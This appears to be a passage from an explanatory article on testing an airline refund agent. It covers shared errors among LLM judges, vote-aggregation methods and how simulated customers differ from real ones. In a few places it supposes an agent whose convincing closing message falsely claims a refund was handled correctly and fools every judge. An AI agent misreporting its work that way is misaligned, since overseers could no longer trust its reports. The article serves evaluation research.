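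| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.7 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

As more voters are added, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if p, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if p is below one half. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the other assumptions of the original theorem, which are that the voters are equally accurate, choose between exactly two options, and aren't influenced by one another or by anything external. The result doesn't depend on equal accuracy, but it does depend on independence.

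Even good independent advisers often disagree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. Their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases, and all 20 give the right answer only 12% of the time. Some disagreement within a panel is therefore normal, and a long run of unanimous verdicts from imperfect advisers is a little suspicious. The questions may just have been easy, but if they weren't, the advisers probably share errors.

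### A chance that all ten share a flaw

To see how much unanimity is worth, suppose each of the airline's configurations reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the agent is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. One report of "safe" is then three times as likely from a safe agent as from an unsafe one. If the configurations are independent, ten such reports favor safety by

(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1.

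If the team began by thinking safety and danger equally likely, it would now be 99.998% sure that the agent is safe.

Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a flaw that makes all ten configurations report "safe" whatever the agent does. For example, every judge might see the agent's messages but not the payment records. The probability of ten "safe" reports is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.479 for a safe agent and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.200 for an unsafe one. Their ratio gives odds of only 2.4 to 1, so the team would be 71% sure that the agent is safe.

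Adding configurations doesn't help:

| Configurations, all reporting "safe" | Odds if they are independent | Odds with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

With even starting odds, unanimous "safe" reports can't raise the odds that the agent is safe above 5 to 1, however many configurations are run, because the probability of unanimity is at most 1 for a safe agent and at least 0.2 for an unsafe one. The odds peak at 3.5 to 1, with three configurations, and then decline. Ten working configurations would all report "safe" only 35% of the time even for a safe agent, whereas flawed ones always would. Ten matching reports therefore raise the probability of the flaw from 20% to 59%, and twenty raise it to 80%.

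Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed, based on experiments with witnesses, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a badly run line-up, where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are bad and the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is bad, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues note that an ancient Jewish court, the Sanhedrin, acquitted defendants if all its judges found them guilty.

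One dissenting report can therefore make the evidence stronger. If nine of the airline's configurations report "safe" and one doesn't, the team can rule out a flaw that forces every report to be "safe." The odds in favor of safety are then 3⁹ × (0.1 / 0.7), or about 2,800 to 1. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that flawed configurations always report "safe." If they do so 99% of the time, nine out of ten gives odds of 18 to 1, which is still better than the 2.5 to 1 from ten out of ten.

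The 20% chance of a shared flaw is invented, and a real team would have to estimate it from what it knows about its test. The team can also lower that chance by checking the test. The airline could build a broken agent that pays everybody and run it through all ten configurations. If the results are all "safe" again, the team has found its flaw. If they are all "unsafe," the team can rule out a flaw that passes every agent, though not one that hides subtler failures. If the chance of a shared flaw fell to 1%, unanimous "safe" results could favor safety by up to 50 to 1.

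### Repeated answers from one model

Different language models can make similar errors even when each model's repeated answers vary independently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Within a question, one model's repeated answers scattered independently around their average, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But two models' average errors on a question had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.6 to 0.7 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

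The same thing can happen when one judge reads a trajectory many times. Suppose 80% of the airline's trajectories are ordinary and 20% are difficult, and a judge labels an ordinary one correctly on 70% of readings and a difficult one on only 40%. A single reading is right 64% of the time, and a majority vote over nine readings is right 77% of the time. With more readings, the vote's accuracy approaches 80%, because it eventually gets every ordinary trajectory right and every difficult one wrong.

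*Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of circumstances in which the voters are right less than half the time. If the judge were right on 55% of readings of the difficult trajectories, its errors would still be correlated, but a majority vote over enough readings would correct nearly all of them. Voting is therefore limited by cases where most voters are wrong together, not by correlation alone.

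Such cases are common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times, using their own prompts. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

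The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. On 77% of its GPQA results, at least 40 of the 50 answers were the same. The majority answer was right in 52% of those high-agreement results (95% interval 44% to 60%), compared with 48% of all its results, so high agreement added almost no evidence that an answer was right.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Ding didn't test models trained to reason at length. GPT-4.1 wasn't the only model that did badly. The smallest model in the family was wrong in 50% of its high-agreement results. The middle model did better, at 36% to 43%, and asking it to reason step by step lowered the figure to 28%. Across all the models and both tests, agreement was somewhat correlated with accuracy (0.20 to 0.59). Agreement was more useful for saving money. Ding calculated that stopping as soon as the answers settled would have required 60% fewer samples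 without adding errors.

In a further experiment, Ding changed the order of the four options in 48 GPQA questions. The middle model's majority answer stayed the same across the different orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Much of the agreement had depended on which letter an option had. The experiment is more encouraging for people who design sweeps, because two reshuffles revealed a problem that asking another 50 times in the same order would not have revealed.

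Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to find out why the wrong answers agreed. They used some of a model's runs on each question to estimate how likely it was to give each wrong answer, then simulated independent answers with those probabilities. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in other runs that reached a wrong consensus. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, it reproduced 59% to 78%. Most of the false agreement on GPQA can therefore be explained without any interaction between samples. If a model picks the same wrong option in 90% of samples, it will produce a large wrong majority even if the samples are independent.

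### Nine judges and about two votes

Using different models as judges should help, because they may make different mistakes. Kohli measured how much it helps, using a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label served as the right answer.

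Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. The adjustment for repeated runs of a scenario, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, also gives the effective number of votes among k judges:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation].

The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

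With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

To measure how much shared errors reduce accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges who had the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard pairs but made their errors independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority and 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel's majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

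All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimity was still useful evidence, because the panel was right 90.9% of the time when unanimous and 63.1% when divided. But if judges of this quality had erred independently, only about one in 10,000 of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, compared with about 900 in 10,000 for this panel.

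Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because 36 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. But the judges also shared errors on pairs where people mostly agreed. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

The variations that a sweep would normally include made little difference to the panel's number of effective votes. It stayed between 2.15 and 2.17 when the prompt was reworded, the order of the labels was reversed or the temperature was raised. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, and choosing the best judge from each family gave 1.93. The most strongly correlated pair of judges came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Most of the judges lowered the panel's accuracy, since removing any one of six raised it.

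These are language-inference tasks, plus one test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, on which the panel had 1.99 effective votes. None involved agent trajectories. Judges of refund runs might share fewer errors if they can look up the payment, or more if they all read the same false statement that a refund went through. The airline would have to measure the correlation between the judges' errors on trajectories that staff have labeled.

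### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Kohli's panel was small, but the pattern also appears in much larger collections of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. In the first collection, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

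Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Part of the reason may be that strong models get the easy questions right, which leaves only the most misleading or mislabeled ones to get wrong. A team that upgrades all its judges will probably get fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be common to the whole panel.

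Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Ding used a stricter one that accounted for each model's preference for certain answer letters. On the questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), while letter preferences alone would predict 38%. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, at 10 of 15. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance. These samples are tiny, and some of the answer keys may be wrong, but a tempting wrong option can make a panel's agreement misleading.

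Shared errors can make a panel less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

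Voting can still help when the voters receive different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings in three ways: with fixed examples, with examples from other points in time, and with a sliding window of the recording. The three methods were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 94.3% of the time, so voting achieved about an eighth of the possible improvement over the best method. The gain was modest, but it came from varying one model's input rather than adding models.

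### Weighting the votes

A simple majority vote wastes information when some judges are better than others and some merely duplicate one another. The best-known way to weight votes, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without knowing the right answers, and gives more weight to judges with lower estimated error rates. It assumes that, for items with the same true label, the judges' errors are independent. Judges that share mistakes often agree with one another, so the method can overestimate their accuracy.

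Kohli found that such weighting hardly helped. On the main dataset, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. Weighting judges by their known accuracy reached 72.2%. Across four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on another.

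Two other studies report much larger gains. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tested ten judges on three tasks. Compared with weighted voting, its method raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.2% on judging whether a passage answers a question, and from 69.4% to 79.2% on spotting toxic comments. A simpler version of the method raised accuracy from 73.7% to 80.6% on checking summaries.

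An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each judge its own tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote alike. If Jᵢ is judge i's vote, scored as 1 or 0, the evidence for a true label of yes is

b₀ + Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ,

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. Ordinary weighted voting has only the first two terms. The pair terms matter when judges agree in different ways depending on the truth. For example, two judges might both say yes to long but incorrect summaries because they like length, so their joint yes should count for less than two separate ones.

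One of the study's theorems describes an extreme case in which each judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth, so no single vote has any value. But when the true label is yes, the judges tend to vote together, in either direction, and when it is no, their votes are scattered. Any method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, while one that measures how closely they agree becomes almost perfect as judges are added. So a low effective number of votes limits methods that only count and weight votes, but it doesn't prove that better analysis is impossible, as Kohli suggests.

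*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to separate the quality of a response from other features, such as length, that sway many judges at once. The method looks for a few hidden factors that explain how the judges' scores move together, and treats one of them as quality. On 12 public datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 small models, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. When the response was only a semicolon, a majority vote accepted it as correct 44% of the time, while CARE never did. CARE also eliminated errors on one of five other such tricks, but on the remaining four it still accepted 37% to 50% of the worthless answers.

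The results differ from Kohli's partly because Kohli mainly tested methods that assume independence, while CARE and the Ising model estimate the dependence. Kohli also compared the panel with its best member and with an ideal independent panel, whereas the headline gains in the other two studies are over other ways of combining votes. Those baselines were sometimes weak. On the summary task, where about half the summaries were correct, a simple majority was right only 56.1% of the time. A method could be much more accurate than that and still be less accurate than one good judge.

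The judges and tasks also differed, so the studies don't establish how well CARE or the Ising model would have done on Kohli's panel. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give some independent support for modeling dependence. Using 174,384 votes by 28 AI models, they found that a model with correlated errors matched the observed results better than one with independent errors, with an R² of 0.967 compared with 0.840, where 1 is a perfect match.

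But these methods can't remove a flaw that affects every judge in the same way. CARE normally assumes that the strongest factor the judges share is quality. If all the airline's judges accept the agent's closing message as true, that factor could instead be how convincingly the agent claims to have followed the rules. CARE would then treat persuasive writing as quality and correct the scores toward it. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor. For the airline, that means having people check some trajectories against the payment records.

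### "Independent lies" in biology and climate science

Biologists had a similar problem long before language models. A mathematical model of a population leaves out most of what is true about the population, so a result may come from the simplifications rather than from nature. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify in different ways, and described truth found this way as the "intersection of independent lies." If the models all lead to the same result, the result is "robust" and probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

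*Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* says that Levins never meant the method to guarantee the truth, and that the phrase recalls old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers. If several newspapers with different owners and different reasons to mislead report the same event, it probably happened. If they all copied one news agency, their agreement is worth about as much as a single report.

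Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that this reasoning is sound only when scientists know that one of their models is true, even if they don't know which. In that case, anything that all the models imply must be true. But Levins's models are all simplifications, and it isn't obvious why a result should be true just because several false models imply it. The result may come from an assumption the models share rather than from how populations behave. Orzack and Sober also asked what it means for models to be independent, since models of the same thing usually overlap.

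Later philosophers defended a weaker version of the idea. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* argues that Levins mainly wanted to justify using several idealized models at all. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* concludes that robustness analysis is a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough." Orzack and Sober's main point holds on either reading, because someone still has to show that the agreement doesn't come from a shared mistake.

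In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker set out conditions under which agreement between climate models would make a prediction more credible. She concluded that scientists couldn't show that the models of the time met these conditions. She didn't argue that the forecasts were wrong, and other evidence, such as well-established physics, can support a forecast even when agreement between models adds little.

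The airline's ten configurations are "lies" in Levins's sense, since none of them is a real conversation with a customer. If all ten produce a "safe" result, the cause is probably something they share. The team hopes it is the agent, but the configurations may also share a payment tool, a set of scenarios and a blind spot in the judge. Varying the wording ten ways can rule out an odd phrase as the explanation, but it gives no information about a payment tool that stayed the same.

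### Tests that fail in different ways

Agreement is strong evidence when each likely way of being wrong would have made at least one of the tests come out differently. The airline can work toward this by listing the ways in which "safe" could be false and choosing a test for each:

| How "safe" could be false | A test that would probably expose it |
|---|---|
| The judge believes the agent's closing message | A program that checks the payment records |
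| The simulated callers give up after one refusal | People paid to try to get a refund |
| The simulated payment tool blocks refunds that the real one allows | A tool built from recorded calls to the real system |
| The scenarios leave out the tricks that callers really use | Scenarios taken from past fraud cases |

In the earlier calculation, nine configurations that all return "safe," with a 20% chance of one flaw common to all of them, favor safety by 2.5 to 1. Suppose the team instead divides the nine into three groups of three, with a different simulator and judge for each group. Each group still has a 20% chance of a flaw that makes its three configurations return "safe," but the flaws are now independent. Each group gives odds of 3.5 to 1, and together they give 3.5³, or about 44 to 1. No group is more reliable than before, but the evidence is stronger because one flaw can no longer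 account for all nine results.

This still assumes the groups have nothing important in common. If there is also a 5% chance of a flaw that affects all three, for instance because the same person wrote every scenario, the odds fall from 44:1 to about 8:1. Even at 5%, the team would gain more by having someone else write a third of the scenarios than by running hundreds of new configurations with the old ones.

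Different kinds of tests are also more useful when they disagree. If a check of the payment records finds wrongful payments in runs that every language-model judge passed, the team knows which runs to investigate and has found an error that a vote among those judges would have missed.

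## Simulated users compared with real people

People are unlikely to share a language model's habits, so having them play the customer is a useful check on simulated tests. Two research groups did this on τ-bench, giving people the instructions a language model normally receives. Both found that simulated users give a misleading picture of the agent, but the groups describe the error differently.

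### 451 people on 165 tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran the larger study, with 451 adults living in the United States. Each participant read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, then chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate batches of people covered all 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent. Four of those models had been further trained to write like users or like people in general.

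To measure how closely each model resembled the people, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behavior: communication style, how much information customers give and how early, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react to errors. Each behavior score averages several features. For each feature, the researchers compare the model's rate, M, with the human rate, H:

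100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, so the politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48.

The fifth score covers task outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, at each level, find the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. They average the gaps, giving levels with more tasks more weight, and subtract the result from 100. The sixth score compares the ratings that simulated and human customers gave the agent in a survey afterwards.

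| Score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

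DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0. The batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a realistic ceiling. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

The index is a poor guide to which simulator will give the right success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, yet it reproduced the agent's success rates with people as closely as another group of people did. If the airline mainly wants a success rate, it should look at the outcome score alone, but a simulator can match people's results for the wrong reasons.

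### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

The agent's success rate was 63.6% with real people. It was higher with most of the general-purpose models acting as users, reaching 77.8%, and lower with the four specially trained models. The researchers attributed the lower rates to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

This is partly because simulated customers volunteer so much information. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number. The human participant answered "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when asked. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, responded to all three requests in full sentences, explaining that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in 3 turns, while the person took 8. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages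 had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

Simulated customers also put up with mistakes. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one human participant repeated "Wrong reservation," while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized for its own confusion and told the agent to go ahead with a different change. An agent that is bad at asking for missing details or calming people down can therefore do well in simulation, where it rarely has to do either.

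The simulated users also rated the agent too favorably. One survey question was whether the agent felt human-like, scored 0 for "no," 1 for "partially" and 2 for "yes." GPT-5.1's average score was 1.11 points higher than people's. It also reported much more willingness to use the agent again than people did, although it was slightly less likely to rate the task as successful.

The success rates come from τ-bench's automatic check, and people often disagreed with it. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement comes from faults in the benchmark, but customers can also be wrong, because they can't see whether the agent issued a promised refund. The airline therefore needs both the automatic check and customers' judgments.

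Telling the model to behave more like a person didn't fix the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and gave fewer details at the start, which brought it closer to people. But the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and it showed no more frustration than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

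The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which a participant played the customer badly. This filter may have removed some of the confusion that real customers show, in which case the true gap is larger.

### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and dialect

*Lost in Simulation* used fewer tasks but a wider range of people, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers first ran the same GPT-4o-based agent on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Sonnet 4.5.

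The researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then chose 18 tasks for the human study, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded in simulation but succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, whereas Zhou and colleagues found mostly overestimates.

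Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the second study defined difficulty. A simulated success rate of 0% can only be wrong by being too low. Some tasks also fall in the 0% group through bad luck, since a task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row. When the researchers reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, so the levels were not very stable. Zhou and colleagues instead based difficulty on the average over all their simulators.

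Luck is a less convincing explanation for the moderate tasks. On a rerun, a group of tasks chosen for a 60% score would tend to move toward the benchmark's average of about 68%, not down to 39%. The overall rate across the six levels was also lower with US participants, at 45.2%, than the simulated rate, which averages 50% by design. The two studies also used different agents, and the older GPT-4o may fail in ways that GPT-5.2 doesn't, but neither study tested this.

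The average for US participants combines groups with very different success rates. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The agent often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong version. It did this in 25.2% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

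A simulated rate of 50% is therefore about right on average for one group of customers and more than 10 points too high for the other. Among participants aged 18 to 34, rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

Failures with simulated customers also had different causes from failures with real people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures, but for only 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood or left out part of the task. A team that reads only simulated failures would learn little about helping a confused customer.

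### What a persona changes

One way to represent more kinds of customer is to give the simulated user a persona. *Lost in Simulation* tried this with a typical name and home city from each country. The average gap between simulated and human success rates shrank by 7.9 points for India but grew by 8.6 for Kenya.

A persona may have little effect on how the model writes. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the human side of 600 real conversations with an AI assistant, with the same goal as each person. A second copy of GPT-4o judged whether the real and simulated users matched on five dimensions. Without a profile of the person, the simulated user matched in only 6% to 8% of cases on the four dimensions that concern manner, such as writing style and pace. When the researchers added a profile built from the person's own messages, with instructions and, where possible,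 quoted examples, the overall match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%.

Those overall figures include the fifth dimension, technical knowledge, where the match rate was already 93%. On the other four, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%. Writing style was the hardest to imitate, at 26.2% even with a profile. One student typed "can u list three things that the government does." Without a profile, GPT-4o turned this into a polite paragraph that began "Hi there!"

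*Real or Robotic?* (2026) compared 100,000 pairs of real and simulated conversations and found that models were better at simulating people who already wrote like the model. A simulation is therefore most likely to miss the customers who write least like a language model, and those customers may give the refund agent the most trouble.

Stronger instructions can produce caricatures. When Zhu and colleagues told models that they were "extremely distraught," Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages were more than twice as long when the τ-bench tasks included directions about mood and manner. Removing those directions raised the agent's average success rate on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, but made almost no difference on airline tasks. An "angry customer" setting in a sweep therefore tests the agent differently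 depending on which model plays the customer.

Adding the profiles of real people lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. When one terse customer asked to cancel the reservations "as listed," the agent canceled four instead of two. But the averages are weak evidence, because drawing a different random set of profiles typically changed a model's airline result by 8 points.

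*Back in Style* (2026) suggests specifying a persona by measurable rates, such as how often the person hedges or uses emoji, instead of by adjectives. For most of the models it tested, this made the personas easier to tell apart. A team can also count these features in the output to check whether the model followed the instruction.

### A thousand personas and one model

Suppose the airline writes 1,000 personas, each with a different age, job and reason for flying, and has one model play them all. If every persona says hello, gives the booking number and thanks the agent, the sweep tests roughly one way of asking for a refund.

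The formula for effective sample size gives a rough idea of the loss. Let ρ be the share of the variation in some outcome that depends on which model plays the customer. As evidence about customers in general, 1,000 personas played by one model are then worth

1,000 / (1 + 999ρ)

personas that are each played by a different model.

For some habits, this number is very small. Zhu and colleagues measured how often six models wrote messages of three or more lines when playing customers without personas. The rates ranged from 1% for GPT-4o to 72% for GPT-5-mini, which implies a ρ of about 0.36. If adding personas doesn't change that habit, 1,000 personas provide only as much information about it as roughly three independent users.

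The loss is smaller for the agent's success rate. The four rates that *Lost in Simulation* reports for different user models imply a ρ of about 0.008, so 1,000 personas would give as much information as about 110 independent ones. Both estimates are based on only a few models. They also don't account for habits that all the models share, such as politeness, which would remain even if each persona were played by a different model.

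### When changing the agent changes the customer

Unrealistic simulated customers can mislead a team even when it uses them only to compare two versions of an agent. Although both versions face the same personas, the agent's replies affect how the simulated customer behaves, so a difference in results may not come from the agent alone. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8% of its workflows with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 92.8% with one that repeated the details of each attempt. With the details repeated, the simulated user did not have to keep track of what it had already tried.

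In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler problem they call user drift, in which the agent changes who the simulated user seems to be. In an experiment with people, each customer's flying experience exists before the conversation starts, and random assignment spreads it evenly between the two versions of the agent. But a model told to play "a 45-year-old woman" has no flying experience until the conversation calls for some. It then makes up whatever fits the text so far, including the agent's messages.

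Suppose the refund agent now explains its decisions in terms of fare rules, and the team tries a version that uses plain language. The simulated customers respond like frequent flyers when the agent mentions fare classes, and like people who fly once a year when it uses plain language. Half of the real customers are frequent flyers, whichever version they get.

| | Fare-rule version | Plain version |
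|---|---|---|
| Success with frequent flyers | 90% | 95% |
| Success with occasional flyers | 50% | 55% |
| Share of simulated customers who act like frequent flyers | 75% | 25% |
| Success rate in the sweep | 80% | 65% |
| Success rate with real customers | 70% | 75% |

The plain version is 5 points better for every kind of customer, but it looks 15 points worse in the sweep. In Lin and colleagues' terms,

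observed effect = true effect + selection bias,

which here is −15 = 5 + (−20). Unlike a bias that raises both versions' rates equally, this error doesn't cancel out in the comparison, because the feature that the team changed is also what changes the mix of customers.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the agent couldn't have changed, such as race or citizenship. They call this a negative control outcome. The airline could ask, "How many flights did you take last year?" Each question goes into its own branch of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence another. For each persona, the researchers then compare the answers under the two versions using the total variation distance:

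½ × Σ |P(answer with version 1) − P(answer with version 2)|, summed over all possible answers.

The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the example it is ½ × (|0.75 − 0.25| + |0.25 − 0.75|) = 0.5. Small samples give a distance above zero even without drift, so the airline should also measure the distance between two batches of runs with the same version. "How patient are you?" would be a poor question for measuring drift, because a bad agent can make a real customer impatient.

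Lin and colleagues tested six models in an opinion survey and in conversations with an agent that recommended books or movies. In the survey, the simulated people read one of two leading statements about immigration. In the conversations, the agent was either positive or negative about a particular book or movie. Answers to the control questions shifted substantially in most cases. The main exceptions were two of the weaker models, whose answers shifted very little in the movie test. The researchers suggest that answers from better models shift more because those models are better at inferring what sort of person would be having the conversation.

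Their remedy is to write the drifting trait into the persona. They ask the simulated user about the trait under both versions, pick one of the two answers at random, and add it to the persona in both versions. For the airline, the persona might become "a 45-year-old woman who flies once a year." This often reduced the drift, but not for every model. In the survey, adding general facts such as income and education at first increased the drift for several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it.

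The study shows that simulated people change with the treatment, and that the measured effects shift as the personas become more specific. It doesn't show how far those effects were from the truth, because no real people took part in the same experiments. Google Research's *ConvApparel* randomly assigned people to either a helpful agent or a deliberately unhelpful one, so its data let a team check whether simulated users react to the difference as people did.

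### Ranking agents instead of imitating people

Some developers only need to know which agent is better. A crude simulator might be enough for that, even if its customers are unrealistic and its success rates are inaccurate.

A simulated searcher apparently has to respond to the quality of results to rank search systems correctly, but it doesn't have to behave convincingly in other ways. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested simulated searchers on ten artificial search systems of known quality. On one set of real search sessions, the simulator that was easiest to tell apart from people put 44 of the 45 pairs of systems in the right order, while the most realistic one got 40 right. A simulator that clicked without regard to relevance did no better than chance. Overall, a common test of human-likeness had almost no correlation (0.09) with correct ranking, although some other measures of realism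 did better. The ten systems varied widely in quality, which made them easier to rank than two versions of one agent.

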